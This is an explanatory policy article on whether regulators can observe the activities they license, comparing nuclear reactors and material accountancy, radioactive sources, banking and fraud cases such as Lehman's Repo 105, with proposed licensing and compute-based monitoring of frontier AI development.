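# Can regulators see what they license? Reactors, banks, radio, drugs and AI development compared

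## What a regulator must be able to see to limit entry

An entry limit is a rule that allows only approved people or firms to carry out an activity. Governments usually enforce one through a licence, which they grant to applicants who meet its conditions and can withdraw from holders who break them. Entry limits apply to nuclear power stations, banks, radio transmitters and the manufacture of controlled drugs. Researchers have proposed a similar rule for developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Whether it could work depends partly on how much of that development a regulator can see.

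To take a simple case, a city that licenses taxis has to supervise licensed drivers and search for unlicensed ones. The taxi office knows every licence holder by name. It can inspect their cars, test their meters and read their trip records, and a driver who refuses loses the licence. A driver who never applied sends the office no records, has no licence to lose and drives a car that looks like any other. To catch him, officers have to watch the station forecourt, pose as passengers or wait for a complaint. If the office supervises well but searches badly, licensing binds only the drivers who chose to apply.

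The state usually has to do the searching. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for a dictionary of economics, that victims can do much of the enforcing through private lawsuits when they know who harmed them. When they don't know, or when injurers are hard to find, society may need public investigators.

The same division of work applies to AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing. The paper separates keeping known computing sites within the rules from finding undeclared ones, and treats tracking newly made chips as a further task. The proposals focus mostly on known sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

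### Five questions about observability

Observability is how well a regulator can learn that an activity is happening, who is doing it and on what scale, in time to act. It comes down to five questions:

1. Can the regulator find the activity from outside, without the operator's help?
2. Can the regulator tie the activity to a person or firm?
3. Can the regulator measure its size?
4. Does the regulator find it in time?
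5. Can the regulator then stop it?

A regulator may be able to see an activity and trace who is doing it, yet be unable to tell whether it needs a licence. An unlicensed taxi drives on public streets and its number plate leads to an owner, but an officer who watches a man step out of the car cannot tell whether he paid for the ride. The regulator must also be able to judge the size of the activity, because most entry limits exempt small activity. A commuter who drives a colleague to work for petrol money, for example, is not running a taxi business.

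How quickly a regulator must detect unlicensed activity depends on the harm it could cause. A city can tolerate discovering an unlicensed driver after a year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard for AI, under which a warning is early only if it arrives before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Stopping the activity is a separate matter, and much of the technical literature does not address it. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, analyze detection but do not specify what response would follow.

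### Detection, penalties and deterrence

A regulator that cannot catch every unlicensed entrant can still discourage most of them if the penalty is large enough. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated the decision to offend as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. Let *Y* be the gain from the offence, *f* the penalty in money and *p* the probability of conviction. The expected utility is then

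EU = *p*·U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)·U(*Y*).

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is money and the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*. The penalty deters when *pf*, the probability times the penalty, exceeds the gain.

Suppose a firm would gain $2 billion by entering a market without a licence. (All sums here are invented.) A $10 billion penalty would deter it if the probability of conviction were above 20%. If the penalty were $1 million, even certain conviction would not deter the firm, because it would still come out $1.999 billion ahead.

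The result depends on whether the convicted firm keeps its gain. In Becker's formula, it does. In another version, from an encyclopedia entry on the economics of crime on FindLaw, a convicted offender pays the penalty and gets nothing from the offence. To deter the offence, the probability of conviction must then exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

| Penalty | Probability needed if the firm keeps the $2 billion | Probability needed if the firm forfeits it |
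|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | above 20% | above 16.7% |
| $3 billion | above 66.7% | above 40% |
| $1 million | no probability suffices | above 99.95% |

Forfeiture helps, and so does stopping the activity before it pays, but neither rescues a trivial fine.

If only the product *pf* matters, as in Becker's algebra, a state can save money on inspectors by letting *p* fall and raising *f* to compensate, but only until the fine equals everything the offender has. A $10 billion fine deters a firm worth $3 billion no more than a $3 billion fine would, so the regulator is back in the table's middle row and needs to catch and convict two such firms in three. Prison terms for executives can add to the penalty, though Polinsky and Shavell note that prison costs society more than fines do. Becker also cites some evidence that offenders respond more to the odds of conviction than to the sentence. In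 two studies from the 1960s, covering seven felonies across American states, the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. Those felonies were crimes such as burglary and robbery, and a company board may weigh its odds quite differently.

Detection is also only part of Becker's *p*, which he defined as the share of offences that end in conviction. A regulator that detects half of all unlicensed entrants and proves its case against a third of those has a *p* of about 17%, which is low enough that the firm in the example above would enter.

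An entry limit also makes offences harder to detect. It penalises operating without a licence whether or not harm has followed, so the regulator has to find the activity before anything has gone wrong, and harm is often what brings an offence to light. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of police, who easily catch a driver who causes an accident but less easily catch one who merely speeds. However, the penalty for a dangerous act can be lower than the penalty for actual harm and deter equally well, which is useful when offenders have limited assets.

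### False alarms and missed cases

Any detection method makes two kinds of mistake. Its false-alarm rate is the share of lawful cases it flags, and its missed-case rate is the share of violations it doesn't flag. Making the method more sensitive lowers the missed-case rate but raises the false-alarm rate, so neither rate means much without the other.

In April 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, could find no published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since reported, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, that their method detected at least 96% of training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) in simulated power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Those figures apply only when the operator does not try to hide the training.

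Those are good figures for supervision. A regulator who checked 20 lawful licence holders once each with such a method would expect 0.2 false alarms. If, for illustration, the same rates held in a search of 10,000 sites, ten of them unlawful, the method would flag nine or ten of the unlawful sites and about 100 lawful ones. About ten out of eleven investigations would then be of lawful sites. The method is equally accurate in both cases, but most of the search's flags are false alarms because violators are rare among the sites it covers.

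The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on what it counts. If a 1% rate applied to every five-minute reading, one lawful site would set off about three false alarms a day. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting alarms per monitored hour and the share of time the monitor spends in alarm. It counts an episode of hidden training as missed if no alarm sounds, however short the episode.

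Mistakes weaken deterrence too, and this holds for wrongful convictions as well as wrongful acquittals. Polinsky and Shavell write ε<sub>A</sub> for the chance that a guilty party, once detected, goes free and ε<sub>C</sub> for the chance that an innocent party is convicted. Deterrence then requires

*p*(1 − ε<sub>A</sub> − ε<sub>C</sub>)*f* > gain.

With a probability of 25% and a penalty of $10 billion, the firm in the example expects to lose $2.5 billion and stays out. If 15% of the guilty go free and the regulator punishes 10% of the innocent, the expected loss drops to $1.875 billion and the firm enters. Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence because a firm that obeys the law may be punished anyway, so it has less to lose by breaking it. It also drives some lawful firms out of the activity.

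### Domestic regulators and foreign governments

A domestic regulator can subpoena people to produce documents or testify, and it can make access to premises a condition of the licence. A foreign government can do neither. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for checking compliance with an AI agreement. Five need little or no consent from the country under suspicion: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which need that country's approval. The other two rely on agreed rules about chip design.

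To monitor energy use, a domestic regulator with the right statute can request electricity-grid data from the power company in writing, whereas Wasil and colleagues suggest that a foreign government might have to obtain such data through espionage.

However, a regulator can subpoena only firms it knows exist, so subpoenas are more useful for supervising firms than for finding unlicensed ones. To find these, a domestic regulator can question the third parties they ordinarily deal with, such as utilities, banks, landlords and equipment suppliers. It can then search those businesses' customer lists instead of the whole country.

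A domestic licensing office also faces different opponents from a treaty inspector. Ansari distinguishes among commercial firms trying to avoid costs, well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups, and states. The licensing office deals mostly with commercial firms, while the inspector may face a government that is helping with the concealment. Evidence that a state could hide a computing site from its rivals is therefore weak evidence that a company could hide one from its own government.

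*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that a domestic regulator is better placed to enforce rules and an international body to verify compliance, and that domestic rules do not reach a foreign provider that sells nothing in the country. A firm that can move its activity abroad can therefore avoid a regulator with subpoena power and be monitored instead by one that relies on satellites.

### How AI systems are made and run

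A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers from data. The size of a training run is usually measured by how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A law can set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which duties apply to a model, as the European Union's AI Act does at 10<sup>25</sup>.

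Developers often follow the first training with fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model for a purpose or improves its behaviour. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips for inference, although serving millions of users takes many more. They also report that most AI computing already went into inference at that time.

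The largest training runs use thousands of AI chips connected in data centres. These specialised processors are far more powerful than those in a home computer. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, that Amazon had announced. Every eight chips draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. If we assume a round figure of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second for each chip, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take the cluster about 145 days. A regulator who learned of such a run after two months would still have time to interrupt it.

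### The argument from detectable computing

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can govern AI through computing power, or "compute", because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large clusters need conspicuous buildings and a great deal of electricity, whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, and the chips and their operations can be counted. Data, algorithms and finished models, by contrast, are information, so anyone with a copy can make more. Sastry and colleagues add that a handful of companies dominate the making of advanced chips, which makes the supply chain a choke point, where a government can watch or stop an activity.

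These properties are more useful for answering some of the five questions than others. Detectability helps a regulator find the activity, quantifiability helps it measure the activity, and excludability gives it something to withhold. None of these properties alone is enough to identify the firm behind a training run or to guarantee that the regulator learns of the run early.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an entry limit based on this argument. Only developers who submit to oversight could gather the chips for a frontier training run, meaning one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Critics object to licensing for other reasons, including its effect on competition, but the proposal also depends on the physical fact that nobody can assemble so many chips unnoticed.

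Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to relying on the visibility of data centres. An owner might put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal which models are inside. They also expect a given level of AI performance to require less, cheaper and more dispersed computing each year, which makes it somewhat harder to govern. But they think the best models will probably keep needing enormous clusters for as long as larger training runs bring better results, so a regulator could lose track of older capabilities and still see the most advanced ones. Ansari is less sure, and writes that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if developers keep getting better at splitting it across distant sites.

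The claim to test is therefore that experience with licensing in other fields may carry over to AI only as far as frontier development stays physically conspicuous, meaning detectable from outside through buildings, heat, power use, emissions or bulky inputs. The older cases can count for or against this claim. For example, governments license banks even though a loan book has none of these physical signs.

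## Nuclear reactors and nuclear material

Generating nuclear power is perhaps the hardest licensed activity to carry out in secret. The uranium and plutonium that reactors use and produce are much easier to hide. Governments have built a separate system for inspecting these materials, with mixed results.

### Power reactors

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the heat raises steam that drives a turbine. Only about a third of the heat becomes electricity. A plant that delivers 1 gigawatt (GW) of electricity must therefore release about 2 GW of heat through cooling towers or into a river or the sea. That is enough to warm 48 tonnes of water by 10 °C every second. Thermal cameras can detect this heat even if the operator hides the reactor under a roof.

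Regulators can spot a large plant earlier, during construction, because it usually takes more than five years to build. Only a few firms in the world can forge the biggest reactor vessels. A running plant needs roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year and a grid connection to sell its power.

Exporting countries watch these purchases. They coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose "trigger list" covers reactors, fuel-cycle plants and equipment specially designed for them. A buyer must accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Exporters can therefore use their control of reactor supply to enforce inspection. Most countries must also declare new nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, a state must send preliminary information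 as soon as it decides to build one.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors. A company needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor and to operate it, so the NRC knows the owner, site and output before the first fuel arrives. The company must also keep records and report safety problems. Resident inspectors work at operating plants and can watch the control room or follow a repair, and the NRC can order a shutdown. Nearly all of this work is supervision. The NRC has little need to search for unlicensed power stations, since a company could hardly build one unnoticed.

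A reactor built to make plutonium can be harder to detect from its physical signs than a power station, because it can be small and need not sell any power. Syria built one in a plain building near the Euphrates, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. The IAEA had not known about it, and concluded only in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Estimates put its output at about 25 megawatts of heat, roughly a hundredth of the waste heat from a large power station.

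### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. As metal, 8 kg of plutonium would fill less than half a litre. Uranium-235, the uranium isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium.

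The deadlines for detecting a theft or diversion depend on how much work remains before the material could go into a weapon. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives these figures:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from most compounds | 1 month |
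| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A regulator that met the one-month goal could still be too late for plutonium metal, which a prepared state could turn into components in 10 days. However, the conversion times exclude transport and final assembly, and they apply only to a state that has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA may also inspect less often in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activity.

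### Why the books do not balance exactly

Inspectors check nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

At a power reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. At a reprocessing plant, where the operator dissolves used fuel and separates out the plutonium, the material is liquid or powder. Some sticks to pipes and some leaves with the waste. Every measurement also has an error, so MUF is rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything.

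The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the expected error for plutonium reprocessing plants as 1% of the material processed between stocktakings. This figure is one standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically scatter. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and takes stock annually therefore has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still. Suppose the errors follow the usual bell curve, and inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. They must then ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. If exactly 132 kg were missing, measurement error would push the result below the alarm level half the time. To reduce the chance of a miss to 5% as well, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

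Detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

That is about 33 significant quantities. If someone took one, the alarm would sound about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a similar result for a real plant. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the same formula to Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, and calculated that the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the safeguards system, argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airports do. With yearly stocktaking, however, raising the false-alarm rate to 20% would increase the chance of noticing an 8 kg loss only to about 23%.

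Taking stock more often helps much more, because less plutonium passes through the plant between one balance and the next. If the error stays at 1% of that amount, the figures for the same plant are:

| Stocktaking | Plutonium processed in between | Error (one standard deviation) | Reliably detectable loss | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
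| Quarterly | 2,000 kg | 20 kg | 66 kg | 8.2 |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 2.7 |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5.1 kg | 0.6 |

Weekly balances would thus reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity. They would also produce two or three false alarms a year if each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm. If inspectors tightened the tests until the chance of any false alarm in a year was 5%, the detectable loss would rise to about 7.3 kg, still just under one significant quantity.

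Slow theft is harder to catch because someone who removed 8 kg over a year would take only about 154 g a week, a tenth of the weekly error. Inspectors could add up the weekly results and look for a trend. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, reducing the uncertainty for the year from 80 kg to about 11 kg and the detectable loss to about 36 kg. But if a badly calibrated instrument gave the same error every week, the errors would add up to 80 kg again, and the extra stocktaking would not help detect slow theft.

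Frequent full stocktaking is also impractical. Lyman points out that it takes about a week at a large plant, including cleaning out the equipment, so a plant that did it weekly would never operate. Operators instead estimate the material still inside the process, a method called near-real-time accountancy.

British Nuclear Fuels told a conference in 2001 that this method was fully operational at Thorp, its reprocessing plant in north-west England. In 2005 the company disclosed that a pipe there had leaked for months, spilling liquid that contained about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. Lyman notes that the plant's accounting staff noticed the discrepancy before its safety instruments detected the leak, but only eight months after the leak began. The plutonium stayed inside the plant and was not diverted, but the case shows how long a large loss could go unnoticed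 at a site whose owner was fully known to the authorities.

Explaining a discrepancy can take longer than finding one. At a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. Much of it was probably dust inside the equipment, but the instruments measured the dust with an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, which was more than one significant quantity. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open, but eventually spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and reported in November 1996 that less than 10 kg remained unexplained.

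The 263 kg figure is the limit of bookkeeping alone. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, which a thief would have to get the plutonium past. An older study in the NRC's files is more optimistic than Lyman about medium-sized plants. It suggests that they could meet the detection goals with suitable design changes, but that plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year would probably need further capability. Lyman replies that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards credited their success above all to open cooperation between the IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator. A state that wanted to divert plutonium would not cooperate like that.

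### Undeclared sites

Accounting can reveal a loss only from stock that inspectors know about. Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on declared material, and it regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War that year, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235.

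One of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium used huge electromagnets, which need a great deal of electricity. The main plant, at Tarmiya, drew its power through a buried cable from a substation several kilometres away, so it lacked the overhead power lines an analyst might have looked for. A defector told American officials about the magnets. In June 1991, Iraq refused to let inspectors into a site, and they photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from it.

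In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found an enrichment plant that used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that need far less electricity than Iraq's magnets. Iran's reporting terms at the time did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz in secret was not in itself a clear breach.

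Iran's next hidden plant, Fordow, lay inside a mountain near Qom and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American, British and French intelligence services had watched it for some time before Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter in September 2009. The three governments made the plant public a few days later. They believed Iran had disclosed it only because it had learned they knew about it.

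In each of these cases, people or intelligence services supplied the lead, and inspectors confirmed it. Satellites could photograph Tarmiya's buildings and Fordow's tunnel entrances, but such photographs do not show what is inside. A regulator who relies on physical signs therefore has to know which buildings to examine more closely.

In response to the discoveries of the early 1990s, the IAEA began a reform programme in 1993 to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that even these powers could not guarantee that inspectors would find every undeclared activity.

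### Iran's uranium after June 2025

A regulator can also lose track of material it has already counted. Inspectors use visits, seals and cameras to keep an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it, which they call "continuity of knowledge". If this monitoring stops, the last inventory gradually becomes less reliable, and later inspections may not be able to reconstruct what happened in between.

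The IAEA's record of Iran's nuclear activities was weakening well before Israel and the United States attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Crisis Group quotes an earlier statement by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that confidence in continuity of knowledge had been declining because Iran would not give inspectors access to their monitoring equipment. The agency was still inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily until the attacks, after which Iran shut inspectors out of the damaged sites.

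Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, by the agency's last estimate. At 60%, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them.

In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the affected sites, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025). Grossi told the agency's board that month that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025), but the missing uranium was not at those facilities.

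The IAEA turned to commercial satellite images. By February 2026 these showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. WTOP News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the agency could not say what the activity was for. It also could not give the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile, although it normally aims to verify such material every month. A new war began at the end of February, and a mid-year report described the missed checks as "long overdue", according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*.

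By November 2026 the gap had lasted more than a year. The IAEA wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the agency could not locate a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. This does not mean that Iran has diverted anything. Grossi had said in June that there was a widespread impression that the 60% uranium remained near Isfahan, but his inspectors could not confirm it.

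Regulators may learn little from a declaration if they cannot visit the site. Iran told the IAEA in 2025 about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

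The IAEA detected the problem early and reported it repeatedly. Its board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, but inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by November. Iran argued that it could not resume normal inspections under the threat of further attacks. The IAEA depends on governments to act on its reports, whereas a domestic regulator could revoke the licence of a company that barred its inspectors and ask a court or the police to enforce the order.

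### Small radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories also use radioactive material, for example to treat cancer or find flaws in welds. These sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but someone could spread their contents with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". Many are small enough to ship as ordinary freight, and satellites cannot detect them. The NRC and the states that share its authority still license them, and rely mainly on sellers to supply only licence holders.

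The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested whether this works:

| Year of report | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Undercover investigators obtained a genuine licence and secured sellers' commitments to supply a dangerous quantity |
| 2016 | Investigators again obtained a licence and secured commitments for a dangerous quantity |
| 2022 | Investigators bought a dangerous quantity from each of two sellers on fraudulent licences, then refused the deliveries |

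These results come from GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). They show that the controls can fail, but a handful of purchases is too few to estimate how often. The NRC had acted on all three recommendations in the 2007 report, though GAO judged its action on one of them ineffective. When GAO published the 2022 results, the NRC had not yet carried out any of the recommendations GAO made in 2016.

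The 2022 purchases involved category 3 sources, the middle category on a five-category scale where category 1 is the most dangerous. A category 3 source contains between one and ten times the amount that could cause permanent injury. For categories 1 and 2, sellers must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator, and a national system records each sale by the end of the next business day. Neither requirement covered category 3 when GAO ran its tests, which is why the investigators succeeded.

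A category 2 source is no easier to see from outside than a category 3 source, but the regulator knows more about where it is because the law requires the seller to check and report. This suggests that licensing can work for physically inconspicuous activities, at least where a regulator can identify the sellers and make them share what they know. The regulator's records still depend on honest reporting by the people who handle the material. In April 2019, police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radioactive devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, meant to release their contents at a shopping mall.

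The NRC and GAO also disagree about whether the looser rules for category 3 sources are a mistake. GAO estimates that a dirty bomb containing a single category 3 source could cause billions of dollars in social and economic damage. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it judges the risk mainly by prompt deaths and direct injuries from radiation, and that its existing rules keep radioactive materials safe and secure whatever their category.

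## Banks and their balance sheets

A bank's assets are mostly other people's promises to pay it, and its liabilities are mostly its own promises to pay depositors. Its balance sheet lists both on a given date. These promises are not visible from outside. A bank with $200 billion in loans can work from the same kind of office as an insurance company, and satellite images cannot distinguish sound loans from bad ones. Regulators still know a great deal about banks because the law requires banks to keep records in a standard form and hand them over. Banking is therefore evidence against the claim that licensing works only for physically conspicuous activities, though bank regulators depend heavily on records that the banks write themselves.

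### Reports, examinations and audits

Every US bank with federal deposit insurance must file a "Call Report" each quarter. The report contains a balance sheet, an income statement and other detailed figures, according to *FFIEC Call Reports*, a catalogue entry from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures deposits. The requirement is older than federal deposit insurance. The Federal Reserve's *FFIEC 041*, a page about one version of the form, traces it to a 1913 law covering state-chartered banks that joined the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

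The FDIC uses Call Reports to decide where examiners should look more closely and to calculate each bank's insurance premium (FDIC, 2023). A bank that understated its risks might attract less scrutiny and pay a smaller premium. Insured banks must follow standard accounting rules in these reports, which makes understating risks somewhat harder. If two banks hold similar loans but report very different losses, an examiner has a reason to ask why.

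Examiners also visit banks, normally for a full examination every 12 to 18 months, and they watch large banks more or less continuously. The Federal Reserve says its examiners meet regularly with managers, review internal risk reports and conduct "horizontal" examinations, which cover the same subject at several banks so that examiners can compare them. Supervisors then rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it) and sensitivity to market risk.

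Larger banks must also have outside accountants audit their annual accounts. An auditor can write to a borrower or another bank to confirm a balance. This is possible because both parties record the same balance. A company's deposit, for example, is an asset in its own books and a debt in its bank's books. To get an invented deposit past the auditor, the company has to forge the bank's reply or find an accomplice there, unless the auditor never contacts the bank.

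### Why few unlicensed banks grow large

These checks cover firms that already have a licence. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful to engage "to any extent whatever" in the business of taking deposits from the public without authorisation, and firms must submit to examination as a condition of that authorisation.

An unlicensed bank has trouble hiding because it needs depositors. It has to advertise to strangers, any of whom may work for the regulator or complain to it. It must also compete with banks whose customers have federal insurance on up to $250,000 each. Without that insurance, it would have to offer much higher interest, which would also attract attention.

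Payments are another obstacle for a firm without a charter (a banking licence). Banks settle with one another through accounts at the Federal Reserve, which such a firm generally cannot open, so it must move its customers' money through a licensed bank. That bank keeps records of the transfers and may ask what they are for.

Deposit insurance and access to payment systems reduce the gain from staying unlicensed, so a smaller penalty or a lower chance of conviction is enough to deter unlicensed banking. They also give honest firms a reason to apply for a licence, and the regulator learns about the firms from their applications. These benefits would not attract someone who needs neither customers nor payments, such as the builders of Syria's hidden reactor, who had nothing to gain by making themselves known. Small deposit-takers who deal only with friends and relatives can also escape notice,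 as can fraudsters who call their customers' deposits "investments", at least until a customer tries to withdraw money.

### Debts that left the balance sheet

A licensed bank can still keep risks out of its records. Before 2008, several large banks set up separate companies that borrowed for short periods and bought longer-lasting loans and securities. The banks left these assets off their own balance sheets and held little capital against them. When lenders stopped funding such companies in 2007, many banks rescued them to protect their own reputations. That December, Citigroup said it would bring $49 billion of these assets onto its balance sheet. Regulators knew such companies existed and could look up a bank's contracts with them, but no contract recorded the bank's willingness to rescue a company it had no duty to support.

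Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 deepened the financial crisis, moved debts off its balance sheet for only a few days at a time. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the collapse, explains how in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010).

Lehman's method began with a repurchase agreement, or "repo". In an ordinary repo, a firm hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan, and the firm records it as one. In the version Lehman called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, and used the larger margin to justify recording the deal as a sale.

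Suppose a firm has $160 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity, which is the owners' stake. Its leverage, or assets divided by equity, is 16. These figures are invented, and the example ignores the extra collateral.

1. Just before the quarter ends, the firm hands over $20 billion of securities for $20 billion in cash and records a sale. Its total assets have not changed.
2. It uses the cash to repay other debts. Assets fall to $140 billion and leverage to 14.
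3. It publishes its accounts for the last day of the quarter.
4. A few days later it borrows $20 billion, buys the securities back and returns to a leverage of 16.

Lehman did this on a larger scale. It reported "net leverage", which excludes some assets and counts only tangible equity. Valukas gives these figures, which include a similar transaction that used shares:

| End of quarter | Securities removed | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without the removal |
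|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

The last column shows that Lehman's leverage did fall over those six months, by about as much as it reported. But Repo 105 hid the true level, which was nearly two points higher than investors believed. Lehman's former financial controller told Valukas that even a careful reader of its public filings could not have discovered its use of Repo 105.

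Government regulators, credit-rating agencies and Lehman's own board did not know about Repo 105 either, but the auditor, Ernst & Young, did. In one working paper, the firm treated a change of 0.1 in net leverage as significant, and Repo 105 changed it by 1.7 to 1.9. Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to bring a negligence claim against the firm. He did not decide whether it was negligent or whether the accounting technically met the relevant standard.

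Lehman could exploit the reporting date because its published balance sheet described a single day. If it had reported its average balance over the quarter, removing $50.38 billion for 10 of the 91 days would have lowered that average by about $5.5 billion and cut its net leverage by about 0.2 instead of 1.8. To get the full benefit, Lehman would have had to keep the securities off its books all quarter, at a higher cost than ordinary borrowing. Regulators who rely on reports can therefore learn more by changing what firms report, without new ways of monitoring them.

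### Wirecard's missing cash

Lehman left out debts, whereas the German payments company Wirecard reported cash that nobody could find. In June 2020, €1.9 billion was revealed to be missing from its balance sheet, according to Commercial Payments International's *ESMA find loopholes in German supervision of Wirecard’s financial reporting*. The money was supposedly in accounts at two banks in the Philippines, but both said Wirecard was not a customer. Banking is easy to check because a deposit should appear in both the customer's and the bank's records, but these deposits appeared only in Wirecard's.

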